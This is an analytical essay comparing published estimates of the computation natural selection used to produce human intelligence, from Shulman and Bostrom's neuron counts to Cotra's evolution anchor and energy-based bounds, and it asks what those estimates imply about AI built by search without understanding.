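# How much computation evolution spent on producing human intelligence, and what that says about search without understanding

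## Blind search, computation and the question evolution is asked to answer

Natural selection produced human intelligence without a designer or any knowledge of how a brain works. It led from the first neurons to animals that do mathematics in less than a billion years. Writers on artificial intelligence have long treated this as evidence about their field's prospects. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, trace the argument to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who thought that evolved intelligence should give engineers confidence, just as birds and bats showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible.

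Engineers have no theory of intelligence from which to design a machine with human abilities, and neuroscience has not yet supplied one. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and got the impression that scientists understand very little about how the brain processes information. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet when he wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. Without that understanding, engineers might instead search, by producing many candidate systems, testing them, keeping the better ones and repeating. Evolution produced human intelligence through such a search. The question is whether people could do the same, and how much computation they would need.

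### Natural selection as a search

A search needs a set of possibilities, a way of moving among them and a test. In natural selection the possibilities are genomes, and the search is a cycle of four steps.

1. Organisms reproduce, and errors in copying their DNA (mutations) make some offspring differ from their parents. Sex adds variety by recombining the genes of two parents.
2. The offspring live in some environment, where their differences affect how long they survive and how many young they raise.
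3. Variants whose carriers leave more descendants become more common, and the others dwindle.
4. The next generation varies around whatever the last one retained, and the cycle repeats.

*Natural Induction*, a paper on whether nature has other routes to adaptation, describes natural selection as "differential survival and reproduction of randomly varying types". *How Was Nature Able to Discover Its Own Laws—Twice?* says biologists have traditionally seen it as a blind algorithmic process, and likens it to the execution of a computer program. The comparison is useful as long as one remembers that the process selects for reproduction and does not aim at intelligence. Larger brains use more energy and often take longer to mature, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that these disadvantages can outweigh the benefits even where clever behaviour helps an animal reproduce.

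The word "blind" applies only to the first step. In the standard account, mutations arise without regard to what would help. For example, a run of cold winters does not make mutations for thicker fur more likely. Some mutations are more common than others, but their frequency does not depend on their usefulness. The second and third steps are far from random, since survival depends on what the variants do. But these steps act only on a variant's present effects, so a variant that would help only in combination with some later mutation gets no advantage from that now.

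Blind search can keep partial successes. It then needs far fewer attempts than drawing complete designs at random until one works, which is what readers sometimes take the term to mean. Suppose the target is a string of 20 positions, each holding one of four letters, as in DNA. There are 4^20 such strings, about a trillion, so drawing whole strings at random takes about a trillion attempts on average. If the search instead starts from a string in which every letter is wrong, changes one letter at random at each attempt, and keeps the change unless it lowers the number of correct letters, it takes about 216 attempts on average. The changes are still blind, so the whole reduction comes from keeping correct letters.

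That saving requires a test that rewards partial success. If the score stayed at zero until all 20 letters were right, the search would have nothing to retain and would again need something like a trillion attempts. Nobody knows how closely intelligence resembles either case. Shulman and Bostrom describe one possible world in which a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and another in which workable designs are rare and no such path exists. A search can also get stuck at a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse even though better designs exist further away. Ray Kurzweil, one of the best-known forecasters of human-level AI, conceded in Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT* that people could not simply set up a huge evolutionary program and wait for intelligence to come out.

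In guided search, something other than chance influences which changes get tried. For example, neural networks are usually trained by using calculus to compute a gradient, which shows the direction in which to adjust each of the network's many numbers to reduce its error on a task. Training adjusts all the numbers slightly in those directions, then repeats the process. A blind search over the same network would change the numbers at random and then test whether the change had helped. People can also guide a search by proposing changes they expect to work, and a trained model can guide one too.

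Guiding a search does not require understanding its results. As Carlsmith notes, training turns computation and data into software that its makers would not otherwise know how to write, and even researchers who can inspect every number in the resulting networks find them hard to interpret.

The line between blind and guided search is not sharp either. Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine* that evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions, and it seems reasonable to treat blindness as a matter of degree too. Natural selection is close to the blind extreme. Shulman and Bostrom observe that it keeps producing mutations that have been reliably lethal, and that it doesn't use statistical similarities in the effects of different mutations. A programmer who stopped a computer from proposing a kind of change that had already failed a thousand times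 would be adding a little guidance.

### Genetic algorithms and the cost of the test

A genetic algorithm is a computer program that imitates natural selection. The programmer decides how to write a candidate solution as a string of symbols, which serves as its genome, and fills a starting population with random strings. The program scores every candidate with a test called the fitness function, discards the low scorers and copies the high scorers with random changes, often splicing together parts of two parents. It repeats this until the scores are good enough or stop rising. Unlike natural selection, a fitness function can reward anything a computer can measure.

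The journalist Edd Gent described a search of this general type, a program that looks for new algorithms, in a 2020 report for *Science*, which Mind Matters (2020) excerpts. The program starts with 100 random combinations of mathematical operations and tests them on a simple task, such as deciding whether a picture shows a cat or a truck. It then creates thousands of candidates and uses computing power to weed them out.

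Scoring candidates usually takes most of the computation in such a search. Making a new candidate means copying a string and altering a few symbols, but scoring it means building whatever the string describes and running it, perhaps many times. Shulman and Bostrom call the fitness function "typically the most computationally expensive component" of an evolutionary algorithm. They think the test in a search for intelligence would plausibly have to simulate a brain's development, learning and thinking. Nobody can tell from a genome alone how intelligent the adult will be. Organisms also evolved in a physical world that already existed, whereas a programmer has to simulate both the candidate's brain and its surroundings. This is why Shulman and Bostrom count neurons rather than organisms when they estimate how much work evolution did.

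### Measuring computation

The unit of computation here is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that the computer stores in a form of scientific notation. FLOP measures the total number of operations, while FLOP/s measures operations per second. Some older papers, including Shulman and Bostrom's, write the rate as FLOPS, which is easy to confuse with the total. The quantities are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For example, 10^19 is nine orders of magnitude above 10^10, or a billion times as much.

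Carlsmith gives figures for ResNet-152, an image-recognition network. It uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train. A V100, a chip that cost roughly $10,000 in 2020, performs about 10^14 FLOP/s. At full speed, it could classify a picture in a ten-thousandth of a second and complete the training in 10^5 seconds, or about 28 hours. A faster chip would take less time, but the total FLOP needed would be the same.

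Suppose someone wants to evolve a better network and scores each candidate design by training it from scratch. If each training run takes the same amount of computation as before, a thousand candidates would take 10^22 FLOP, or about three years on that one chip. Writing down the thousand designs, even at a million operations each, would take only 10^9 FLOP, thirteen orders of magnitude less than scoring them.

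The unit is harder to apply to a brain, because neurons do not perform floating-point arithmetic. They send one another electrical pulses (spikes) across junctions called synapses. A FLOP figure for a brain therefore refers to how much arithmetic a computer would need to do what the brain does. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge over the river is made of steel. Studying the steel bridge might give a number of bricks that would certainly be enough, but it would not give the smallest number that would do. The question of how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to also has no answer until someone says what the comparison is for.

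The most common method multiplies the number of spikes that cross synapses each second by an assumed number of FLOP per spike. Carlsmith cites round numbers from the physicist Max Tegmark: 10^11 neurons, 10^4 connections per neuron and one firing per second. The product is 10^15 events per second, or 10^15 FLOP/s if each event takes one FLOP. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so by this estimate one brain would perform about 10^24 FLOP in that time.

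The result depends on the modelling assumption that each event counts as one FLOP. A modeller who thinks that the chemistry inside each synapse matters to thought will count far more than one FLOP per event, and one who thinks that only the average activity of large groups of neurons matters will count less. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computation needed to emulate a human brain at different levels of detail. Their figures, as Carlsmith reports them, span 28 orders of magnitude, from 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of neuron populations to 10^43 FLOP/s for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules.

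The top of that range probably reflects the computation needed to simulate molecules more than the computation needed to think. Sandberg later worked from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for each irreversible step of computation, and concluded that a brain running on 20 watts can perform at most about 2 × 10^22 such steps per second. Carlsmith does not consider this kind of limit airtight, but he finds related arguments persuasive. He thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and he puts the chance that the task requires more than 10^21 at under 10%. He warns that these numbers are rough, and that FLOP leave out memory and the movement of data, which matter just as much to what a computer can do. His two figures differ by a factor of a million. Any estimate of the total computation done by nervous systems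 over evolutionary history includes that uncertainty, as well as uncertainty about how many animals there were.

### The complexity brake

Some critics of AI forecasts doubt that anything can substitute for understanding. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves argued in a 2011 article, *The Singularity Isn't Near* (extracts reproduced in *Existential risk from AI*), that people cannot create the software for superhuman AI without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. Across the sciences, they saw progress slow as researchers went deeper into a natural system, because describing it took more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. They called this pattern the "complexity brake".

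Natural selection produced cognition without any theory of cognition, so the growing difficulty of such theories cannot have held it back. This does not refute the brake, which is a claim about how understanding progresses, but it casts doubt on the further assumption that the software has to come from understanding. How much doubt depends on whether anyone could get enough computation to search without understanding.

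Copying an existing brain is an alternative to search, and would avoid the computation needed to find one. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that people could scan a brain in enough detail to run a working copy without knowing how it works. According to the summary in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen and Greaves had already argued that turning even a good scan into a working model requires a good understanding of how the parts behave. That objection is harder to apply to evolution, which had no brain to copy and no knowledge of the parts.

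There are three main views on what follows from evolution's example. The first is that evolution proves that search without understanding can work, and that the computation it used is an upper limit on how much such a search needs. The second is that evolution used so much computation that blind search must be hopelessly wasteful, in which case rapid self-improvement by AI systems, with each generation designing a better one, will have to wait for understanding. The third is that we can infer little about AI either way from the amount of computation evolution used.

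## How evolution's computation has been estimated

Nobody can measure how much computation evolution used, so every published figure is a product of a few rough inputs, usually the number of animals, the computation per animal and the length of time. Some estimates start instead from the sunlight that has reached Earth or the number of atoms in living things. The results range from about 10^40 to 10^60 FLOP.

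People use "evolution's computation" to mean either the work that nervous systems did over the history of life or the work a computer would have to do to rerun that history, or something like it, and end up with human-level intelligence. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a review from a 2023 mentorship programme, observe that critics of the estimates do not explicitly separate the two. The rerun could take much more computation than the original, because the computer would also have to simulate the environment, or much less, if the programmer finds a way to test candidates without simulating their whole lives.

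### Counting creatures

The most direct way to measure evolution's search is to count its attempts. In 2004 the computer scientist Eric Baum estimated that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived on Earth, a figure that Shulman and Bostrom describe as very rough. Baum wanted to show that evolution could not have relied on brute force, meaning trying possible genomes one after another until one worked. Even 10^40 attempts would only be enough to try every DNA string of about 66 letters, far short of the roughly three billion in the human genome.

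The lower end of Baum's range is harder to accept. Shulman and Bostrom cite a count of 4 to 6 × 10^30 prokaryotes (bacteria and other cells without a nucleus) alive today. If Baum's creatures include microbes, the present population alone exceeds that lower figure.

Converting a count of creatures into FLOP also requires an estimate of the computation per creature. A bacterium has no neurons, a fruit fly has about 10^5 and a human has nearly 10^11. Shulman and Bostrom add that an engineer could skip much of what evolution did. Computers run on electricity, so nobody has to reinvent the molecules that supply cells with energy, and molecular evolution may have accounted for a large part of all selection. Shulman and Bostrom therefore count neurons, starting with the first nervous systems, less than a billion years ago.

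### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom begin with the roughly 10^19 insects, which they say dominate animal life on land by weight. A honeybee has just under a million neurons and an ant about 250,000, while many smaller insects may have only a few thousand. Shulman and Bostrom give every insect the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly, a deliberately high estimate, and get 10^24 insect neurons. They multiply this by ten to allow for birds, reptiles, mammals and copepods (small crustaceans), which brings the total to 10^25 neurons alive at any one time. Humans add less than a ten-millionth of that total, because before farming there were fewer than 10^7 people, with fewer than 10^18 neurons among them.

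To simulate those neurons through a billion years of evolution in a single year, a computer would have to run a billion times faster than real time. The required speed is therefore the number of neurons, times the FLOP/s needed to simulate one neuron in real time, times 10^9. Shulman and Bostrom estimate this at 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s.

That figure is a speed, so to compare it with the other estimates, which are totals, we multiply it by the number of seconds in a year, about 3 × 10^7. The choice of a one-year run doesn't affect the total, because a computer that took ten years would need a tenth of the speed to do the same work.

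The whole width of the range comes from how much computation is needed to simulate one neuron, which depends on the model used. Shulman and Bostrom list four kinds. The one that needs the least computation represents groups of neurons as units, without simulating individual cells. The next is a very simple model of a single neuron. The Hodgkin–Huxley model uses equations for the flow of electric charge through the cell's membrane, and a multicompartmental model divides the cell into many segments and simulates each. The table shows the result for each kind, calculated from Shulman and Bostrom's inputs.

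| Model of the neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed needed to finish in a year (FLOP/s) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons as units | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Multicompartmental | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

The top of the range matches Shulman and Bostrom's 10^44 FLOP/s, but the bottom does not match their 10^31. They say the least demanding neuron models need two or three orders of magnitude less computation than the simple ones, which need 1,000 FLOP/s. That leaves at least 1 FLOP/s per neuron, which puts the bottom of the range at 10^34 FLOP/s. Reaching 10^31 would require a model that uses only 0.001 FLOP/s per neuron.

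Their next remark also fits the larger number better. They write that a century of continued Moore's law, the long-running growth in computing power, would not close the gap between their range and the fastest supercomputer of the time, which ran at 10^16 FLOP/s. At the pace they quote, a factor of ten every 6.7 years, computing power would grow by about fifteen orders of magnitude in a century. The supercomputer would then reach almost exactly 10^31 FLOP/s, still a thousand times short of 10^34. Because of the slip, anyone who converts the printed figure into a total gets 3 × 10^38 FLOP, a thousandth of what the inputs imply.

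The corrected low end assumes 1 FLOP/s per neuron, which is very low even for insects, whose neurons have fewer connections than a human's. Tegmark's figures for the human brain come to 10^4 FLOP/s per neuron. Applying that rate to every neuron would bring the total to about 3 × 10^45 FLOP.

### Cotra's evolution anchor

The best-known estimate comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, on when "transformative AI" might arrive. She defined this as AI with at least as large an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. To guess how much computation training such a system would take, she used several biological quantities as reference points, or anchors. The largest, the evolution anchor, is the computation done by all nervous systems since the first neurons. According to a 2022 summary of the report by the research institute Epoch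 AI, this anchor treats evolution as a very large search over possible brains and environments that eventually stumbled on the human brain. Cotra gave the anchor a weight of only 10% in her forecast.

Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, quotes her derivation in full. It has four steps.

1. Virtually all animals have neurons, so the first nervous systems probably appeared around the time that animals split from other forms of life, about 600 million years ago. Cotra rounds this to 10^16 seconds.
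2. Between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes, the group of small worms that includes *C. elegans*, are alive at any time. Cotra takes 10^21.
3. She assumes that each worm performs about 10^4 FLOP/s, so together they perform 10^25 FLOP/s.
4. Multiplying 10^25 FLOP/s by 10^16 seconds gives 10^41 FLOP.

Cotra bases her estimate of evolution's computation on nematodes. She found that today's seven billion humans, at 10^15 FLOP/s each, perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, which is close to the worms' total. But for most of history there were far fewer people or none. With Shulman and Bostrom's figure of 10^7 people before farming, the human total falls to 10^22 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the worms'. Cotra thinks the number of animals with tiny nervous systems has probably stayed about the same, so she uses the nematode as the "average ancestor" for the whole period. The phrase is a little misleading, because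 the 10^21 worms are the entire living population, and nearly all of them are on branches of the evolutionary tree that never led to humans.

Cotra rounds the time down to 10^16 seconds. Six hundred million years is about 2 × 10^16 seconds, and a billion years, which she also mentions, is about 3 × 10^16, so without rounding the total would be 2 or 3 × 10^41 FLOP. The difference doesn't matter, because the estimate is meant to be accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

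The anchor equals the computation of 10^17 human brains running for thirty years at 10^15 FLOP/s. Epoch AI put the number of people who have ever lived at about 100 billion (10^11). If each had lived for thirty years, the anchor would be a million times larger than all the computation that human brains have ever done.

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post looking back at Cotra's forecast, mistakenly gives her evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP. Her own derivation gives 10^41. A separate estimate in the literature, which starts from sunlight, does give 10^45.

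Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP is close to the corrected low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, 3 × 10^41. The agreement is partly luck, because two differences between the estimates cancel, so it should not count as two independent methods reaching the same answer. Cotra's 10^4 FLOP/s for *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, is about 33 FLOP/s per neuron, while Shulman and Bostrom's low end assumes 1. But her 10^21 worms have only about 3 × 10^23 neurons, around a thirtieth of the 10^25 that Shulman and Bostrom count. Combining their number of neurons with Cotra's FLOP/s per neuron gives about 10^43 FLOP.

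The same exercise also casts doubt on Alexander's claim that the anchor is right to leave out all animals except nematodes as a rounding error. At 33 FLOP/s per neuron, 10^19 insects with fruit-fly brains would perform 3 × 10^25 FLOP/s, three times as much as the nematodes. The true figure for insects may be well below that, because so many have smaller brains than a fruit fly, but nobody has shown that it is negligible.

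The weakest input is probably the estimate of 10^4 FLOP/s for a worm's computation. The number of nematodes comes from samples of soil and sediment, and the date of the first animals comes from fossils and DNA comparisons. When Cotra was writing, there was no comparable way to check the worm estimate, because nobody had a faithful simulated worm to measure.

### From sunlight to computation

Ege Erdil, an AI forecasting researcher, proposed a method based on life's energy supply rather than on counts of ancient animals. Almost all of that energy comes from the sun, and physics limits how much computation a given amount of energy can support.

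The limit is Landauer's principle. When a computer erases a bit, a memory cell that could have held either a 0 or a 1 ends up in one fixed state. The cell has become more orderly, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to become at least as much less orderly, which they do by absorbing heat. The smallest possible amount of heat is

E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.4 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.69. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, this comes to 3 × 10^-21 joules for each bit. A computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid the charge. Ordinary computers erase bits all the time, and they use far more energy than the minimum.

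Ahuja and Schmidt set out Erdil's calculation. Earth takes in about 4 × 10^24 joules from the sun each year and radiates about as much back into space. Erdil first prices an erasure at 3 K, close to the temperature of empty space, where it costs only 3 × 10^-23 joules. A year's energy would then pay for about 10^47 erasures. He reduces this number for four reasons:

- Each FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, which removes two or three orders of magnitude.
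- Real physical systems use much more energy than Landauer's minimum, which removes four or five.
- Most of the energy that reaches Earth plays no part in evolution, which removes two or three.
- Earth's surface is at about 300 K rather than 3 K, which removes two.

Erdil estimates 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. The reductions total ten to thirteen orders of magnitude, so the same reasoning could give anything from 10^43 to 10^46. Only a small part of the estimate comes from a hard physical limit. At 300 K, a billion years of sunlight could supply the energy for about 10^54 bit erasures. The nine orders of magnitude between that number and 10^45 FLOP come from Erdil's judgement about how brains and ecosystems use energy.

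Ahuja and Schmidt sought a tighter bound by replacing Landauer's minimum with the efficiency of the human brain. They divided the brain's FLOP/s by its power use to get FLOP per joule, and applied this to Earth's energy. A second version counts the energy in all the food a person eats, which gives fewer FLOP per joule because most of that energy goes to the rest of the body. They argue that the average joule of sunlight must have produced less computation than a joule used by a human. The atmosphere reflects or absorbs about half of the incoming energy before it reaches the ground. Their upper bounds are 6 × 10^40 FLOP for the brain version and 2 × 10^40 for the body version, with best guesses of 9 × 10^37 and 2 × 10^37.

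These results would put Cotra's anchor slightly too high, but they do not follow from the method as described. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. A billion years of sunlight at 4 × 10^24 joules a year is 4 × 10^33 joules, which at the brain's efficiency would yield 2 × 10^47 FLOP. This is about two billion times Ahuja and Schmidt's best guess. Their calculation is in a spreadsheet, which may apply discounts that their text does not mention, or there may be an error. They published the work as a draft and warned that it might not be fully fact-checked. Their figures are therefore poor evidence that the true number is below 10^41.

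Recalculated with the inputs above, the brain-based estimate is close to Erdil's. Reducing it by two or three orders of magnitude, as he does because most sunlight plays no part in evolution, leaves between 2 × 10^44 and 2 × 10^45 FLOP. The estimates are close because his other reductions amount to assuming that living things get between 3 × 10^12 and 3 × 10^14 FLOP from a joule, a range that includes the brain's efficiency. Both estimates suggest a ceiling of around 10^45 FLOP. This is compatible with Cotra's figure but cannot confirm it, because the true number could be anywhere below the ceiling.

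Ahuja and Schmidt also point out that simulating a natural process on a computer can take more energy than the process itself. Ripples in a pond use very little energy, while a detailed simulation of them might keep a large computer busy for days. A limit on the computation that life performed therefore doesn't limit the resources needed to simulate the history of life together with its physical environment.

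### The missing environment

Sempere raised this objection to Cotra's anchor. Her total covers the computation done by neurons, but neurons respond to what an animal sees, touches and smells, so rerunning evolution would also require simulating the animal's surroundings. He gave the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, which needs a computer to keep track of the board as well as run the network that chooses the moves. He did not know how large the omission was, but thought it might be many orders of magnitude.

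Sempere offered two reference points. The video game *Minecraft*, with its simple world of blocks, needs hardware capable of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. A £1.2 billion computer built to simulate the atmosphere runs at 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, and simulating the rest of the planet would take additional computation. He did not turn these rates into totals, but Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that a billion years would take 5 × 10^27 FLOP for *Minecraft* and 4 × 10^29 FLOP for an older atmospheric simulation that ran on a 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s machine.

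These figures are totals for the whole period, though they are easy to mistake for speeds. They are more than eleven orders of magnitude below Cotra's total of 10^41 FLOP, so adding them makes almost no difference. If they were speeds, they would exceed her estimate of 10^25 FLOP/s for worms, and the environment would take far more computation than the brains. The totals are probably also too high for a world of that kind. The atmospheric model needed only 4 × 10^16 FLOP to simulate a day, so a billion years of weather would take about 10^28 FLOP. Even the 60-petaFLOPS machine, running for 10^16 seconds, would perform only 6 × 10^32 FLOP.

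All these calculations assume one shared world with little detail. Weather models divide the atmosphere into blocks that are often kilometres wide, which is too coarse to represent the grains of soil a nematode lives among. If each of Cotra's 10^21 worms instead needed surroundings that took as much computation as a game of *Minecraft*, the environment would take 5 × 10^32 FLOP/s and a total of 5 × 10^48 FLOP, which is 50 million times as much as the brains. The environment and the brains would take equal computation if the surroundings took 10^4 FLOP/s per worm. Whether that would be enough depends on how much of the world has to be simulated for selection to favour intelligence, which nobody has established.

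Misha Yagudin, who discussed the problem with Sempere, suggested judging it by how much computation the environment would add. An addition of 10% would fall within the precision of the estimate. An environment that required ten times as much computation as the brains would make the estimate a mistake, and a factor of 10^10 would make it a disaster. By this standard, some of the figures above are small enough to ignore and others are large enough to undermine the estimate.

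Jennifer Lin, in a review of Cotra's report that Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, made a similar objection and listed what a rerun would need besides neurons: a large enough space of possible brain designs, a complex environment, and some way of connecting each brain to that environment, such as a simulated body with sense organs and limbs. Given how good virtual worlds already were, she did not expect the environment and connection to be a technological obstacle, but she thought, without giving a number, that they could take a significant fraction of the total computation.

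Sempere proposed finding the least detailed world that might still produce intelligent life, then estimating the computation needed to simulate it. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about twenty hours on this and gave up. They considered including only the detail that human senses can perceive, but this would leave out the microbes that have shaped human evolution. They also considered using a smaller planet and skipping the long periods in which little changed, but found no principled way to decide how small the planet could be or which periods were safe to skip. They noted that each of these choices also weakened the appeal of the evolution anchor, which is that it starts from something that really happened, because an estimate for the smallest sufficient world would be speculation about what might have happened instead.

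### Simulating every atom

A more radical objection is that there is no special reason to count neurons. The blogger Meandering Moose argues in *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* that brain activity matters when a child learns because learning improves the brain, but evolution improves the genome. What an animal learns during its life does not improve its genes, and its thoughts affect evolution only through survival and reproduction, as the work of its heart and gut does. On this view, evolution's computation includes everything that happened to every organism and its surroundings, and because evolution changes DNA, the natural level to simulate is molecular.

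Meandering Moose's estimate starts with 10^28 atoms in a person and 10^10 people, then multiplies by 10^6 to cover other life and the environment. It counts one operation per atom per second for 10^16 seconds. The post gives the number of atoms as 10^40 and the total as 10^70 operations, but the inputs multiply to 10^44 atoms and 10^60 operations. Ahuja and Schmidt also use 10^60 and think 10^70 is a typing error. The corrected total is about 10^19 times Cotra's anchor, not 10^30 times as the post claims.

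Even the corrected estimate is poorly supported. The factor of 10^6 is a guess, and the post acknowledges that one operation per atom per second is much too low. Atoms affect one another, so the computation needed to simulate them grows faster than their number, and ordinary molecular simulations advance in steps of about 10^-15 seconds. The assumed rate is therefore too low by at least fifteen orders of magnitude. An estimate based on simulating molecules would be far above 10^60 operations.

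The argument about genomes is better than the arithmetic. Selection does act on whole organisms and does not single out neurons. An engineer rerunning the search, though, could change what is tested. A simulated animal needs no working liver if the program supplies its energy, but its brain has to run in some form because the engineer wants to score the brain's performance. This is a reason to count neurons when estimating the computation a rerun would need, whatever their importance in natural selection. It doesn't settle how to describe the original process.

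Shulman and Bostrom discussed the problem of simulating the environment in 2012, before Cotra wrote. They accept that a physically realistic world would take far more computation than a toy one, and that accuracy down to the smallest particles would be infeasible. But they doubt that evolving intelligence would require such realism. Programmers already develop AI systems in very abstract settings, such as theorem-proving in a world of symbols or tournaments between players of simple games. They argue that it would be surprising if the best environment for evolving intelligence were the one that copied nature most closely. An environment designed for the purpose could reward abstract reasoning and general problem-solving, whereas nature often rewarded fast instincts or sharp eyesight. They also think that a good test could evaluate a candidate with far fewer operations than it would take to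 simulate its brain over a lifetime.

Shulman and Bostrom's proposal to design an environment that favours intelligence seems a good reply to anyone who insists that a simulation of evolution must model molecules. It gives weaker support to any particular estimate of the total computation, since they do not describe such an environment or estimate how much computation it would need. The proposal also requires the designer to have some idea of which surroundings favour intelligence, which nobody had to know for natural selection to work. That is much less than a theory of how brains work, but it means that saving computation on the environment takes a little understanding.

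### The estimates side by side

The table gives each method with its inputs. Where the published result does not follow from the inputs, it shows both figures.

| Method | Main inputs | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatures (Baum) | All creatures that have ever lived | 10^30 to 10^40 creatures | Computation per creature |
| Neurons (Shulman and Bostrom) | 10^25 neurons at 1 to 10^10 FLOP/s each, for a billion years | 3 × 10^41 to 4 × 10^51 FLOP (the printed low end implies 3 × 10^38) | Bodies and surroundings |
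| Evolution anchor (Cotra) | 10^21 worms at 10^4 FLOP/s each, for 10^16 seconds | 10^41 FLOP | Other animals, bodies and surroundings |
| Sunlight, Landauer's limit (Erdil) | 4 × 10^24 joules a year for a billion years, with large discounts | 10^45 FLOP, as a ceiling | The extra cost of simulating nature |
| Sunlight, brain efficiency (Ahuja and Schmidt) | The same energy at the brain's FLOP per joule | 6 × 10^40 FLOP published; 2 × 10^47 from the stated method | The extra cost of simulating nature |
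| Sunlight, body efficiency (Ahuja and Schmidt) | The same energy at the whole body's FLOP per joule | 2 × 10^40 FLOP published; about 4 × 10^46 from the stated method | The extra cost of simulating nature |
| One coarse world (Ahuja and Schmidt, from examples like Sempere's) | Hardware for *Minecraft* or a weather model, for 10^16 seconds | 5 × 10^27 to 4 × 10^29 FLOP | Brains, and any fine detail |
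| Every atom (Meandering Moose) | 10^44 atoms at one operation a second, for 10^16 seconds | 10^60 operations (printed as 10^70) | Interactions between atoms |

None of these figures allows for the possibility that Earth was unusually lucky in producing intelligence. The neuron counts all start with the first nervous systems, though there is an argument for starting later.

Estimates that count only brains depend most on how much computation it takes to simulate one neuron, which varies by ten orders of magnitude across Shulman and Bostrom's models. The number of nematodes is uncertain by a factor of about a hundred, and replacing 600 million years with a billion less than doubles the total. When the environment is included, its level of detail matters most, because simulating every atom takes more than thirty orders of magnitude more computation than a coarse model of the weather. The figure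 of 10^41 FLOP therefore depends on assuming that each neuron takes little computation to simulate and that the environment takes almost none, and biology does not settle either assumption.

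## The view that evolution proves search without understanding can work

The argument from evolution's success does not depend on the accuracy of these figures. If natural selection found human intelligence with no knowledge of brains, then some finite amount of search is enough, whether that amount is 10^41 FLOP or 10^60. But people who make this argument usually want to draw a stronger conclusion, that engineers can also produce intelligence, and fairly soon.

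### Flight and engine power

Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, pointed out that the number of attempts needed to find the best design by trial rises exponentially with the number of parts. With ten options for each of 20 parts, there are 10^20 arrangements. A designer who builds four subassemblies of five parts and perfects each one separately has to try only 4 × 10^5, plus some more to fit them together. The result will probably be less efficient than the best possible design, but the designer can reach it. Moravec thought evolution had worked this way, building proteins from amino acids, then cells, organs and animals. Since the same arithmetic applies to biology and technology, he concluded that designing an equal of any evolved thing cannot be impossibly hard.

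Moravec compared AI with flight. Birds had already shown that flight was possible, he argued, but people lacked a good enough engine. A machine with too little power for its weight is extremely hard to get off the ground, whereas with enough power even a shingle will fly. Once engineers had some poor aeroplanes to learn from, they could refine the aerodynamics, and within a few decades their aircraft far surpassed birds. Moravec thought computer speed was to AI what engine power was to flight, and that the computers of the 1970s were about a million times too slow.

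In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978) he added that moderate intelligence had evolved several times, in octopuses and birds as well as mammals, so its evolution could not depend on improbable leaps. He also compared the pace of evolution with that of electronics. By his dates from the fossil record, evolution took 300 million years to get from the first neurons to worms, about another 300 million to reach simple vertebrates, and 300 million more to reach humans. He put the matching stages in electronics thirty years apart, with switches by 1920, computers by 1950 and semi-intelligent machines by 1980. He therefore expected truly smart machines by 2010.

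They did not arrive on time, and slow hardware cannot be the whole explanation. Moravec's million-fold increase comes to about 10^12 simple steps per second, while the fastest supercomputer that Shulman and Bostrom could cite in 2012 ran at 10^16 FLOP/s. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), an unsigned file from the computer directory of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, had warned that there was no guarantee the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. The comments also include a point in the engineers' favour, that evolution could never have reached some possible designs.

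The comparison with engines also leaves out how much computation the search takes. Moravec estimated the speed a computer would need to run a program as capable as a human, not the computation needed to find that program. A computer could easily be fast enough to run the program but many orders of magnitude too slow to find it.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* presents an imaginary sceptic about flying machines, who points out that evolution took billions of generations of billions of individuals to produce birds. The sceptic suggests that engineers may have to evolve their machines too, adjusting the blueprints after each generation of crashes. They didn't have to, so a long evolutionary history does not prove that engineers need an equally long search. But flight is a poor example of blind search, because the Wright brothers succeeded with partial understanding,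 having tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel before their first powered flight.

### Two arguments from the same fact

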